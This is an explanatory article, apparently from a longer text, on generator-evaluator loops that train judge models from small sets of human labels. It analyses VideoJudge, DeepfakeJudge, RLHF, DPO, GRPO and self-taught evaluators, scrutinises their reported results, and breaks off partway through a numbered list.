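# Generator-evaluator loops: scaling human feedback into supervision of reasoning

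## Human labels, judge models and the supervision of reasoning

A generator-evaluator loop extends a small set of human judgments to a much larger body of AI output. One model, the generator, writes outputs. Another, the evaluator, rates them, and developers keep the rated outputs that pass a test, such as agreement with a trusted label. They then use these to train another model, the judge, to rate outputs that no person has read. Researchers build these loops because people can label only a small share of what AI models produce, and because most of those labels record which answer is good but not why.

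Deepfake detection, the task of telling real images from ones that AI has made or altered, is a clear example of the missing "why". In *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection*, Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026) trained a detector that writes a short explanation before it answers. One of their test images, generated by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, shows a woman with oil on her face. The detector correctly called it a deepfake, citing an unnatural sheen on the skin and eyes "a bit too bright and perfect". Anyone who knows where the picture came from can confirm the answer, but the explanation is harder to grade. Oil makes skin shine in genuine photographs too, so the sheen may not be evidence of a deepfake. Hopf and colleagues consider the explanation reasonable, and the eyes may give the picture away, but nobody has labelled the explanation, so there is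 nothing to check it against.

Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, found that existing systems for explaining deepfakes frequently blame lighting or colour when the real defects lie in an object's shape or texture. Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*, report on a public contest in which each team had to classify 200,000 images and explain every classification. The five finalists scored between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1 at telling real from fake, but only between 0.34 and 0.42 at citing the right visual evidence. The lower figures may overstate the problem, since a language model computed them by matching each explanation against one reference text, and a team lost marks for spotting a genuine flaw that was not in the reference. Even so, the teams that were better at detection were not always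 better at citing evidence, as the team with the weakest detection of the five had the second-best evidence score. *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026) describes the third-placed entry, in which a detector decides whether an image is real or fake and a language model with no part in that decision then writes an explanation for it.

### Learning from human preferences

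Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was already the standard way to train on human judgment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers teach a language model to follow instructions. Second, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, whose recipe was the accepted one around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The reward model could then score any number of further answers without a person having to judge them.

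The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula comes from assuming that every answer has a hidden positive strength p, and that A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing through gives the version above. Equal scores give A an even chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score has no meaning by itself. In training, the penalty for each pair is −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected). If the answer that people preferred leads by 2, the penalty is about 0.13. If the other answer leads by 2, the penalty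 is about 2.13, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it.

That number leaves out much of the annotator's judgment. The comparison records the same preference for A whether the annotator rejected B for a false date or for rudeness. Annotators sometimes also record how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes that developers usually discard this and keep only which answer was preferred.

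### Judges that write before they rate

A judge model can return text as well as a score. The simplest version needs only an ordinary language model and a prompt. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots, which instructs the model to compare two answers, give a short explanation, and then name the winner in a fixed format. The explanation is the judge's rationale, and the final choice or rating is its verdict. Because each word a language model writes depends on the ones before it, the rationale can affect the verdict only if it comes first. Some judges are pairwise, choosing the better of two outputs, and others are pointwise, scoring a single output. Each format has its own drawbacks and errors.

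The evidence is mixed on whether a judge gives better verdicts when it writes its reasons first. In *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model write rationales, then trained one reward model with the rationales in its input and another without them. The rationales barely changed accuracy, which went from 69.2% to 69.1% on pairs that tested helpfulness and harmlessness, from 58.7% to 59.6% on instruction following, and from 77.2% to 78.1% on mathematics. Judges rewarded simply for writing a rationale and picking the human favourite did worse than a plain Bradley-Terry reward model. The paper's own method, which used the Bradley-Terry formula inside a rationale-writing judge, did better than both, so reasons can help with the right training. Still, Lambert finds that judges of this kind tend to score lower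 than ordinary reward models on tests of reward models. The case for written reasons therefore rests at least as much on giving people something to read and dispute, and giving developers something to train on, as it does on accuracy.

### Three ways to train a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to copy example answers. Developers collect prompts with the answers they want and adjust the model to assign a higher probability to each successive word of those answers. To train a judge this way, they need example rationales and verdicts, and the judge will learn from bad examples as readily as from good ones.

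In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers supply a preferred and a rejected output for the same prompt. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but with the model's own probabilities in place of reward scores, so developers do not need to train a separate reward model.

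Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains a model on its own outputs. The model writes a group of outputs for one prompt, and a reward model or some other grader scores each of them. An output's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a judge gives four stories the scores 2, 3, 3 and 4, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is about 0.7, and the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The advantages would be the same if the judge scored every story one point lower, but if it ranked the stories in the wrong order, training would make worse stories more likely.

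### Supervising the answer or the reasoning

GRPO reinforces whatever earns the reward, even if the reasoning behind it is bad. Hopf and colleagues used a variant of it to train the detector that cited the sheen on the oiled face. One part of their reward depended on whether the output followed the required format, and the other rose as the detector's estimated probability of a fake came closer to the true label. Neither part depended on whether the description matched the picture, so the reward supervised the detector's answer but not its reasoning.

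People rated the detector's explanations nearly as highly as human-written ones, with averages of 3.57 and 3.83 on a 1-to-5 scale of whether the flaws described were really there. But the detector earns the full reward for a correct answer even if the description before it is false, and real-or-fake labels cannot reveal the error.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of the alternative in mathematics. It compared reward models trained only on whether a solution reached the right final answer (outcome supervision) with those trained on whether each step was sound (process supervision). A program could check the final answers, but people had to label the steps. They marked about 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Each reward model then had to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions to each problem from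 a set of recent science and mathematics exams. The process-supervised model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for a majority vote among the candidates.

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so that comparison is confounded, but a smaller experiment with matched data supported the same conclusion. Human labels would have been too expensive for this experiment, so Lightman and colleagues used their large step-trained model to label the data for the small ones. Generator-evaluator loops also rely on a model in place of human labellers, but they need more information than step labels contain, since a negative label shows where a solution goes wrong without explaining the error.

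### Too few labels, or work too hard to label

The obvious remedy is to have people label the reasoning too, but two separate problems can limit this. There may be more work than people can label, even if they could judge it well. The work may also be too hard for them, so that they would misjudge many outputs even after reading every one. Researchers call methods that address either problem scalable oversight.

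In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) address the shortage of human labels. In one experiment, they trained a small model to write 1,000-word stories, with a much stronger model standing in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded samples. A competent reader could grade any one of these stories, but at five minutes each, grading them all would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

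Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that human feedback may stop being informative once a model approaches or passes human ability in a domain. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that people may need help from models to find errors in work at or above expert level.

When expert labels are reliable but scarce, developers can check a judge model by comparing its labels with an expert's on a small sample. This check is unreliable when the work is too hard for the expert, because a judge that matches the expert's labels perfectly also reproduces the expert's mistakes. A judge's success where labels are merely scarce is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on work that people cannot judge.

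Deepfake explanations belong mostly with the scarce labels, partly because Kuckreja and colleagues told their annotators which images were fake and, for edited images, what the editing instruction had been. Someone without that information might find the job hard. Developers can't simply have a model write the explanations instead. According to *XPlainVerse* (2026), a large collection of images with explanations, naive prompting yields inconsistent and often hallucinated rationales, so the model's text has to be checked before it is used as training data.

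### The loop in five steps

A generator-evaluator loop builds that check into the making of the data. Designs differ, but the full sequence runs like this:

1. People label a small set of seed examples, if possible with reasons as well as verdicts.
2. The generator writes many outputs for those examples. Some designs give it a target rating, the score that its output should deserve, so that the collection contains bad work as well as good.
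3. The evaluator rates each output, and developers keep the outputs whose rating agrees with the target or with a known label.
4. Developers train the judge on the surviving outputs, ratings and rationales, using SFT, DPO or GRPO.
5. The judge scores new outputs, and its scores become the reward for training a generator.

A project can stop after the fourth step and use the judge only to measure quality. Human judgment enters only at the first step, unless developers collect more of it later. The later steps apply that judgment, including any errors in it, to many more cases.

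Researchers use "iterative" to describe two different kinds of loop. Kuckreja and colleagues revise examples without changing the generator or evaluator. When the evaluator's rating misses the target, the generator uses the evaluator's written feedback to rewrite the output, until the rating matches the target or the permitted attempts run out. Ye and Benton update the judge. They train a generator on the judge's scores, pause to collect fresh expert feedback on the generator's new outputs, use it to revise or retrain the judge, and then continue. Revising examples gives cleaner data about the outputs that the loop began with. If developers keep updating the judge with new feedback, it can learn about kinds of output that appear only as the generator changes.

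## Building a judge's training data from a small labelled set

Training a judge requires poor and middling answers as well as good ones, each with a rating. A set of questions with one good answer each is only enough to train a model to answer them. Developers could collect the worse answers from weak models and pay people to rate them. *VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cheaper method, in which a generator makes good answers worse by a chosen amount and an evaluator rates the results without seeing that amount. The resulting judges rate written answers to questions about videos. DeepfakeJudge, built by Kuckreja and colleagues, applies the same algorithm to explanations of deepfakes.

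### Writing to a target rating

Each seed example consists of a video, an instruction and a gold answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the gold answer counts as a 5 without further checking. The loop then fills in the rest of the scale:

1. The generator writes four new answers, one for each target rating r from 4 down to 1. Its prompt contains the instruction, the gold answer and a detailed text description of the video.
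2. The evaluator reads the same material and the new answers. For each answer it returns a rating r̂ and its reasons.
3. If |r − r̂| ≤ α, where α is the largest gap that the developers tolerate, the answer joins the training data with r as its label.
4. If the gap is larger, the generator rewrites the answer using the evaluator's reasons, and the evaluator rates the new version. This repeats for up to T rounds. An answer that still misses its target then drops out.

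The prompts define each level. A 4 has minor slips, a 3 conveys the general idea with noticeable errors, a 2 has serious flaws and relates only loosely to the video, and a 1 is wrong or unrelated. The generator must also keep every answer about as long as the gold one, because otherwise a judge could learn to rate answers by their length.

Suppose a video shows a step exercise class. According to the gold answer, some participants look confused, and at the end the main woman stops and walks towards the camera. The generator has to write an answer that deserves a 2. Its first draft is "People take part in a step class, some of them confused, and at the end the main woman walks up to the camera." The evaluator rates this 4, because the draft leaves out only that she stopped. The gap is |2 − 4| = 2, so the draft fails. When a rating is too high, the rewriting prompt tells the generator to make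 the answer worse by adding invented details, distorted facts or vagueness. The second draft is "Some people practise a dance indoors while a woman walks around." The evaluator rates it 2, because the activity is wrong and the ending is missing. The gap is now 0, so the loop stores the video, the instruction, the second draft and the label 2. The clip comes from the VideoJudge prompts, but these drafts and ratings are invented.

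The tolerance α matters because the stored label is the target rating, not the evaluator's. With α = 1, an answer written to merit a 2 would be labelled 2 even if the evaluator had rated it 3. The VideoJudge rewriting prompt calls for a new version whenever the two ratings differ, which amounts to α = 0.

Even then, the rule compares only the two numbers, not the reasons behind them. An evaluator can arrive at a 2 by misreading the description, and if the target was 2, the answer passes. This is a problem when training a judge that has to write a rationale, because the evaluator's reasons are the obvious text to train it on.

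The evaluator stays fixed, unlike a judge that is retrained on its own filtered judgments, so more rounds can't correct a mistake it makes consistently. More rounds can also give it more chances to pass a wrong answer by an occasional mistake. If every attempt misses its target and the evaluator has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing each one, the chance that it passes a wrong answer within three attempts is 27% (1 − 0.9³).

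### From 25,000 seeds to 103,825 pairs

Waheed and colleagues took their seeds from three existing collections of video instructions and answers. They removed near-duplicates and sampled 25,000 examples. After running the loop, they kept only the instructions that had an answer at all five ratings. That left 20,765 instructions (83% of the seeds) and 103,825 rated answers, five per instruction.

The same answers also supply the training data for pairwise judging. Each set of five answers forms 10 pairs, and in each pair the answer with the higher rating counts as the better one, so nobody had to compare them by hand. This gives 207,650 pairs in total. The researchers used a random half to save computing time, which left 103,825 pairs, the same as the number of answers.

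The 4,235 instructions that dropped out presumably had at least one answer on which the generator and evaluator could not agree. If so, the judge is trained on the easiest cases to grade.

Waheed and colleagues first checked the ratings automatically with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with the gold answer. The score fell steadily from 11.0 for answers rated 4 to 3.0 for answers rated 1. Lower-rated answers therefore differ more from the gold answer, as intended, but the same paper criticises BLEU for missing differences in quality that people notice.

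The human check is more informative. The generator and evaluator disagreed most often about answers around ratings 2 and 3, so the researchers sampled 250 pairs with one answer rated 2 and the other rated 3. Two annotators saw the video, its description, the instruction and both answers, and chose the better answer. One agreed with the loop's ranking on 92.4% of the pairs and the other on 93.6%. They chose the same answer on 94.8% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance agreement is corrected for. Both annotators rejected the loop's ranking on only 11 pairs.

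The check supports the order of the ratings where they are least certain. It also eases one worry about the evaluator, which had the gold answer while rating, because annotators without it reached nearly the same rankings. But the annotators only compared answers, so the check cannot establish that an answer labelled 2 deserves a 2, or that the evaluator's reasons were sound.

### How the video judges performed

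The researchers made the judges by fine-tuning two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models that accept images and video. The two sizes have about 3 billion (3B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. They trained two judges at each size, one that rates single answers and one that compares pairs. They compared these judges mainly with the 32B and 72B models of the same family, which had no judge training.

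The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model chose the better answer when it did not write reasons first. The loop produced both the answers and the labels for the first test. The second test consists of the pairs on which the two annotators agreed in the human check. The third, VideoAutoArena, is an existing set of competing answers from video models, labelled with human preferences.

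| Test | Answers from | Labels from | 3B, before → after training | 7B, before → after training | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoJudge | the loop | the loop | 75.0 → 95.8 | 84.6 → 98.6 | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| VideoJudge-Human | the loop | two people | 81.0 → 90.7 | 82.3 → 93.2 | 90.7 | 93.2 |
| VideoAutoArena | video models | people | 52.2 → 64.7 | 71.4 → 87.5 | 90.6 | 89.8 |

On the loop's own test, the 7B judge beats the 72B model by more than five points. The two tie on the human-checked pairs, and the 72B model is slightly ahead on VideoAutoArena. When the models write reasons first, the 72B model scores 94.5% against the 7B judge's 93.7% on the human-checked pairs, a difference of two pairs out of 237, and 89.8% against 85.5% on VideoAutoArena.

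The first test is circular because the same loop produced both the test's answers and labels and the judge's training data. Any quirk in how the generator spoils answers, or in how the evaluator rates them, therefore appears in both the test and the training data. A judge that has learned the quirk gains points that a general-purpose model cannot. The results on human labels suggest that this explains the 7B judge's lead over the 72B model, but not most of the judge's improvement over its own starting point.

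The results for single answers are also mixed. VATEX-Eval is a set of video captions with several human ratings each. A common measure of error on it is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between a judge's ratings and the labels. The 3B judge had an RMSE of 1.33, the 72B model 1.40 and the 7B judge 1.46. A 0.6B text-only model, given written descriptions of the videos, had an RMSE of 1.44, so this measure hardly separates strong judges from weak ones. On LongVideoBench, which has multiple-choice questions with known answers, the 7B judge rated the correct option above a wrong one 66% of the time, up from 57% before training, but the 72B model did so 71% of the time and the 32B model 73%.

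According to the paper's abstract, the 7B judge outperforms both larger models on three of four benchmarks. For single answers, this is true only if one chooses a measure that favours the 7B judge on each benchmark. On LongVideoBench, for example, the 7B judge has the largest average gap between its scores for correct and wrong options, but it scores the correct option highest less often than the larger models do.

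Waheed and colleagues also trained a 3B judge to write a rubric before rating an answer. The rubric describes what an answer to that question would look like at each level from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the rubrics used in training. With a tenth of the rated answers as training data, the judge's average error on tests made by the loop fell from 1.15 rating points to 0.59, close to the 72B model's 0.54.

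One question was about what a man was wearing while he climbed a rock. The gold answer mentions only a grey vest. The 32B model's rubric gave a 5 only to answers that also listed his harness, shoes and rope, so the gold answer would have scored below 5. The trained judge's rubric required "a tank top and shorts", which fits the question better but is still more than the gold answer contains.

### How DeepfakeJudge turns marks on images into rated explanations

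The seeds for VideoJudge contain a good answer to each question, but no human explanation of why it is good. Kuckreja and colleagues collected more detailed labels for DeepfakeJudge. Six trained annotators labelled 1,500 fake images. For each flaw, they chose a category from a list of 14, drew a box around the affected area and wrote a short description. The categories include shadows that point in different directions, garbled lettering, and the wrong number of fingers or chair legs. After ten shared practice images, the annotators worked on separate sets. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71.

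The judge's seed data is a mix of 1,025 real, fully generated and edited images from three existing collections. A separate set of 500 real images and 424 fakes from newer generators is used to test the explanations that other models write.

GPT-4o-mini turns the annotators' marks into a gold explanation of four to six sentences. Its prompt requires it to treat the marks as hints, write as though it were just looking at the image, and use at least four cues, one each about texture, lighting, shape, and edges or depth. If an annotator marked only a deformed hand, the model must find the other cues by itself, and it may invent them. Real images have no marks, so their gold explanations contain only GPT-4o-mini's own account of why the image looks natural.

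Some of the gold explanations are questionable. One, for an edited image of a man staring straight at the viewer, describes his direct gaze as suspicious because the context supposedly "suggests remorse or conflict". A direct gaze isn't a visual defect, and the idea of remorse may have come from the editing instruction. The loop still gives this explanation a 5. A careful reader might well prefer a more cautious version that describes the gaze as "a bit unusual" and leaves open whether the image is edited, but the loop gives that version a 3.

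From there, the procedure is the same as in VideoJudge, with GPT as both generator and evaluator. The prompts for both roles include the image, the correct label, the gold explanation and the annotators' marks.

Explanations of a fake picture of a train show how the levels differ. The gold explanation cites overly smooth surfaces and shapes that fuse together in the upper right. The version rated 4 mentions the same flaws less precisely. The version rated 2 describes the train as "a little off" but says it might just be a poor photo. The version rated 1 mentions no flaws and calls the image "definitely real".

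Kuckreja and colleagues then added a step that VideoJudge lacks. For each accepted explanation, including the gold one, a model writes four paraphrases that keep every factual claim. The paraphrases are meant to stop the judge from recognising ratings by their phrasing.

The researchers appear to have used 825 of the 1,025 seed images for training and the other 200 for testing. The paper does not state this split, but it fits the totals for both single ratings and pairwise comparisons. For single ratings, 825 images × 5 ratings × 5 wordings gives the 20,625 training explanations, or 25 per image, and 200 images × 5 ratings gives the 1,000 test items. For pairwise comparisons, 825 images × 10 pairs × 5 wordings gives the 41,250 training pairs, of which the researchers used half, and 200 images × 10 pairs gives the 2,000 test pairs.

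Kuckreja and colleagues released four judges fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL, a pointwise and a pairwise one at both 3B and 7B. Training a 7B judge took four hours on two GPUs. The pointwise judge writes a short rationale and then a rating, while the pairwise judge only names the better explanation. Neither needs the gold explanation or the annotators' marks, but both need a label for the image (real, fake or edited), so developers can use them only on images whose origin they already know.

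### DeepfakeJudge against larger models

For a human-labelled test, two expert annotators each rated 100 explanations and compared 100 pairs. Kuckreja and colleagues kept only the cases on which the two agreed. According to the project page, 155 cases remained, which is consistent with about 90 pairs and 65 single ratings.

In the table, pairwise accuracy is a percentage, and a lower RMSE is better. Qwen-3-VL-235B is an open model with more than 30 times as many parameters as the 7B judge, and its "Thinking" version reasons at length before answering.

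| Model | Pairwise, loop labels | Pairwise, human labels | RMSE, loop labels | RMSE, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepfakeJudge-3B | 94.4 | 96.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| DeepfakeJudge-7B | 96.2 | 98.9 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.3 | 89.8 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.7 | 94.2 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Qwen-3-VL-235B | 93.2 | 99.4 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Qwen-3-VL-235B-Thinking | 90.8 | 95.5 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

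As with VideoJudge, the small judge's lead in comparing pairs depends on whether the loop or humans made the labels. It beats Qwen-3-VL-235B by three points on the loop's labels but trails by half a point on human ones. Half a point is less than one pair in 90, so the human-labelled test can't reliably show which model is better. The paper's text states that the larger model trails on both tests, but its table contradicts this.

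The 7B judge does keep its lead in rating single explanations when tested on human labels. Its RMSE is 0.50, against 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini, the best of the other models. Part of this lead may come from the judge having learned, over some 20,000 examples, where this project draws the line between a 3 and a 4, while the other models have only the prompt's description. Correlation is less sensitive to that advantage because it does not penalise a model for being consistently too harsh or too lenient. The 7B judge has a smaller but still clear lead on correlation with the human ratings, at 0.95 compared with 0.86 for both GPT-4o-mini and the large Thinking model.

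Keeping only the cases the annotators agreed on made the human test easier. Before this filtering, the annotators' ratings differed from each other by an RMSE of 0.62, so the judge's RMSE of 0.50 afterwards does not show that the judge is more reliable than a person. One annotator gave the same rating as the loop to 89% of the explanations, and the other to 73%. In the pairwise task they agreed with the loop 91% and 95% of the time, so they confirmed its order more consistently than its exact ratings.

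Kuckreja and colleagues also used the 3B judge to score explanations by about 15 models on the 924 separate images. Qwen-3-VL-235B received the highest average, 3.59 out of 5. It was also the most accurate at telling real images from fake ones, and the researchers count this match in the judge's favour. But the judge's prompt includes the correct label and ties the lowest ratings to wrong classifications, so a model that detects fakes better will tend to score higher even if its descriptions are no more accurate.

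A small user study tested the gold explanations. Ten people from the authors' universities looked at 20 images, each with explanations from four sources, and chose the best. By majority vote, DeepfakeJudge's explanations won on 14 images (70%), Qwen-3-VL-235B's on 4 (20%), and those from GPT-4o-mini and an older dataset called SIDA on 1 each (5%). Leaving out the two images won by GPT-4o-mini and SIDA, the chance of winning at least 14 of the other 18 by luck is about 1.5%, which matches the paper's significance test.

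This study's result suggests that the human annotation helped. GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of explanations, and the main difference was that it had the annotators' marks for the set that won on 14 of the 20 images, but not for the set that won on one. The sample is small, and the prompts may have differed in other ways too. The study didn't use the judge, so it doesn't test the judge's ratings.

### What the evaluator has that the judge lacks

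Both projects deliberately give the evaluator the gold answer, and DeepfakeJudge also gives it the annotators' marks. Checking an explanation against a reference is easier than judging it from the image alone, and the results are used to train a judge that has only the image. But agreement between the generator and evaluator is weaker evidence than it seems. They work from the same reference and the same definitions of the ratings, so they could agree on a bad label, as they apparently did about the man's gaze.

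The evaluator's prompt also presents the candidates together, so the evaluator can rank four versions of the same explanation against each other, whereas the pointwise judge rates one at a time.

In the supplement to their paper, Kuckreja and colleagues address the charge that the loop merely confirms its own preferences. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from outside the loop, rate the spoiled explanations in place of the evaluator. It gave the target rating 89% of the time, close to GPT's 92%. After GPT rewrote the mismatched explanations, Gemini's agreement with the target ratings rose to 95%. This is good evidence that the ratings are not peculiar to one model, because rewriting that only catered to GPT's preferences should not have raised Gemini's agreement.

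Gemini presumably used the evaluator's prompt, which includes the gold explanation, so the experiment does not remove that reference. The results still give a rough idea of how much the gold explanation helps. Gemini's ratings correlated with the targets at 0.96 when it was the evaluator, but its correlation was 0.83 when it was an ordinary judge on the loop's test, without the gold explanation. The figures for GPT are 0.97 and 0.87. These gaps are only approximate because the two tasks used different sets of explanations. The 7B judge reached 0.93 without the gold explanation, which suggests that training passed on much of the evaluator's advantage.

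Kuckreja and colleagues also argue that the generator never receives the evaluator's numerical rating, only its written criticism. This is hard to reconcile with the rewriting prompt, which gives the generator different instructions depending on whether the evaluator's rating was above or below the target. They describe the human-labelled test as fully independent of the loop, but only its labels are independent, since the loop wrote the explanations in it.

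### Artificial and natural mistakes

Checking the loop's answers against human labels can confirm that the loop ranks them correctly, but it can't establish that a judge trained on deliberately damaged answers will recognise mistakes in answers that were meant to be correct.

DeepfakeJudge's spoiled explanations contain cues that natural ones may lack. The generator's prompt calls for vague or hedged wording at low ratings and wrong classifications at the lowest. A judge told that an image is fake can therefore give a 1 to an explanation that concludes "definitely real" without using the image. Paraphrasing does not remove this last cue, because the paraphrases must keep each explanation's conclusion. Running the same test without the images would show how well a judge can perform using these cues alone.

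Training the 3B judge without paraphrases doubled its RMSE from 0.69 to 1.39 and lowered its pairwise accuracy from 94.4% to 89.1%. Kuckreja and colleagues conclude that this judge had been overfitting to style. Having less data may also have contributed, since removing the paraphrases would leave a fifth as many examples unless the researchers added others to replace them.

The technique of damaging good reasoning to train a critic predates both projects. In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) applied it to mathematical word problems, among other tasks. They took correct equations and changed a number, swapped an operator or removed one. They then trained a small critic model to identify the error, for example that the operator in a certain step was wrong. A second model used this feedback to correct its own equations, and got 47.2% of them right with the critic and 39.8%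 without it. When GPT-3.5 generated the errors in the training data instead, the figure was 44.1%, though that training set was also smaller.

Artificial errors were thus useful, but the critic was far from perfect. With feedback from a flawless critic, the same model would have reached 66.0%. Paul and colleagues examined 100 cases by hand and found that the critic failed on equations with several mistakes. This is a plausible weakness in a critic trained on damaged copies of correct work, since a model that has misunderstood a problem seldom gets just one thing wrong. VideoJudge and DeepfakeJudge use prompts that request a mixture of errors at low ratings, which should reduce this particular mismatch with real errors.

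Training judges on spoiled answers carries over to natural mistakes. VideoAutoArena tests this most directly, because its pairs come from models' genuine attempts to answer. Training raised the 7B judge's score by 16 points on VideoAutoArena and 14 on the loop's own test, and the 3B judge's score by 13 and 21. When the judges wrote reasons first, both improved more on VideoAutoArena than on the loop's test.

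High accuracy on the loop's pairs doesn't carry over to VideoAutoArena's natural pairs well enough to make a very small judge dependable. Without written reasons, the 3B judge is right on 95.8% of the loop's pairs but only 64.7% of VideoAutoArena's, so testing it only on loop-made answers would badly overestimate it. The 72B model drops only from 93.2% to 89.8%, which suggests that the natural pairs are not much harder for every model.

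There is much less evidence about the judge's accuracy on deepfake explanations. Kuckreja and colleagues ran their 3B judge on human-written explanations of face-swapped images from a dataset called DD-VQA, and it gave an average rating of 3.18. They report no human ratings of those explanations, so we cannot tell from the average whether the judge was right. In one of the rationales they print, the judge criticises an explanation for suggesting that the person pictured is underage, which the image does not support. In another, written for an explanation it rated 5, the judge copies the prompt's definition of a 5 word for word and mentions nothing in the picture.

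## Teaching a judge to reason from labels that record only a verdict

The rationales in DeepfakeJudge began with boxes and notes that annotators had made on each image. Most human data has only ratings or choices, with no reasons for a judge to copy. Developers can have the judge write its own reasons and use the human labels to decide which ones it learns from. In rejection sampling, they train the judge only on its judgments that reach the right verdict. In reinforcement learning, they reward the judge for right verdicts and let its reasoning change in whatever way earns the reward.

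### Keeping the judgments that reach the right verdict

Rejection sampling of this kind goes back to the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method for training models on questions with known answers. For a judge, the question is which of two outputs is better, and the known answer is the label. The judge writes several judgments of each pair, each a rationale followed by a verdict. Developers discard the judgments whose verdict differs from the label, train the judge on the rest, and repeat with the new judge.

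Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Generative Reward Models* with an 8B Llama model and 61,000 labelled pairs of answers to general instructions. The model chose the labelled winner 67.8% of the time before training and 67.4% after it was trained to copy judgments that reached the right verdict. Training with DPO, which also used the judgments that reached the wrong verdict, raised accuracy to 73.9%, about the same as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model.

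The DPO judge generalized better to unfamiliar material than the Bradley-Terry model. In another experiment, the researchers trained on mathematics, code and logic, then tested on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a widely used collection of answer pairs for testing judges. The DPO judge scored 87.2%, the untrained model 76.6%, and the Bradley-Terry model below chance.

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why wrong judgments help. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is right for some pairs of answers, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is right for others. A model that copies both may learn the sentence pattern without learning when each version applies. Contrasting a right and a wrong judgment of the same pair emphasizes the part that differs.

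The judge model Con-J writes eight judgments of each pair of answers, and DPO trains it to prefer judgments whose verdict matches the human choice over those whose verdict doesn't. If all eight reach the same verdict, the model writes two more, one after being told that the first answer is better and one after being told that the second is, so even a hard pair yields one right and one wrong judgment. A 7B model was trained this way on about 120,000 human choices for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. It agreed with people 72.4% of the time on creative writing, compared with 69.4% for a scalar reward model trained on the same choices. On mathematics and code, the two were within a percentage point of each other.

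*Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge* (Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) extended the same pairing to ratings from 1 to 5. In 62% of comparisons, human evaluators preferred the rationales of a judge trained with two rounds of DPO to those of a judge trained only by copying. But the DPO-trained judge had started from data with written rationales, so DPO was improving reasons it had already learned to write.

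### Known winners without human labels

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) trained a judge without any human preference labels by constructing pairs of answers in which one was designed to be worse, so the winner was known in advance. A model first answered an instruction. It then wrote a similar but different instruction and a good answer to that one, which served as the losing answer to the original instruction. The losing answers were therefore fluent but off the point. This method produced a judge that scored 83.8% on RewardBench, compared with 80.7% when the model was prompted directly for a bad answer.

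The researchers took about 20,000 instructions that people had written to a chatbot and sampled 15 judgments of each pair of responses. They kept one correct judgment per pair, chosen at random, and dropped any pair that had none. In each of five rounds, they retrained the original Llama-3-70B model on judgments from the previous round's judge. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over the five rounds, while the same procedure with human-labelled pairs peaked at 87.0%.

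The judge's agreement with people rose by less than that gain, from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench and from 65.5% to 71.0% on another human-labelled set. Copying correct judgments worked here, although it had failed for Mahan and colleagues. The artificial pairs do not explain the difference, since copying also worked with the human-labelled ones. The model here was almost nine times larger, which may have helped, but the researchers did not try smaller models.

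Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, applied the idea to a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images as well as text. They started with an 11B Llama model and 100,000 questions about images, and repeated three stages:

1. The model makes pairs of answers. For open questions, such as requests for a caption, it writes a description and then a version with errors added. In one example, glass skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys become colonial buildings of 10 to 15. For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. The most common answer becomes the winner if it appears at least five times, and a random different answer becomes the loser.
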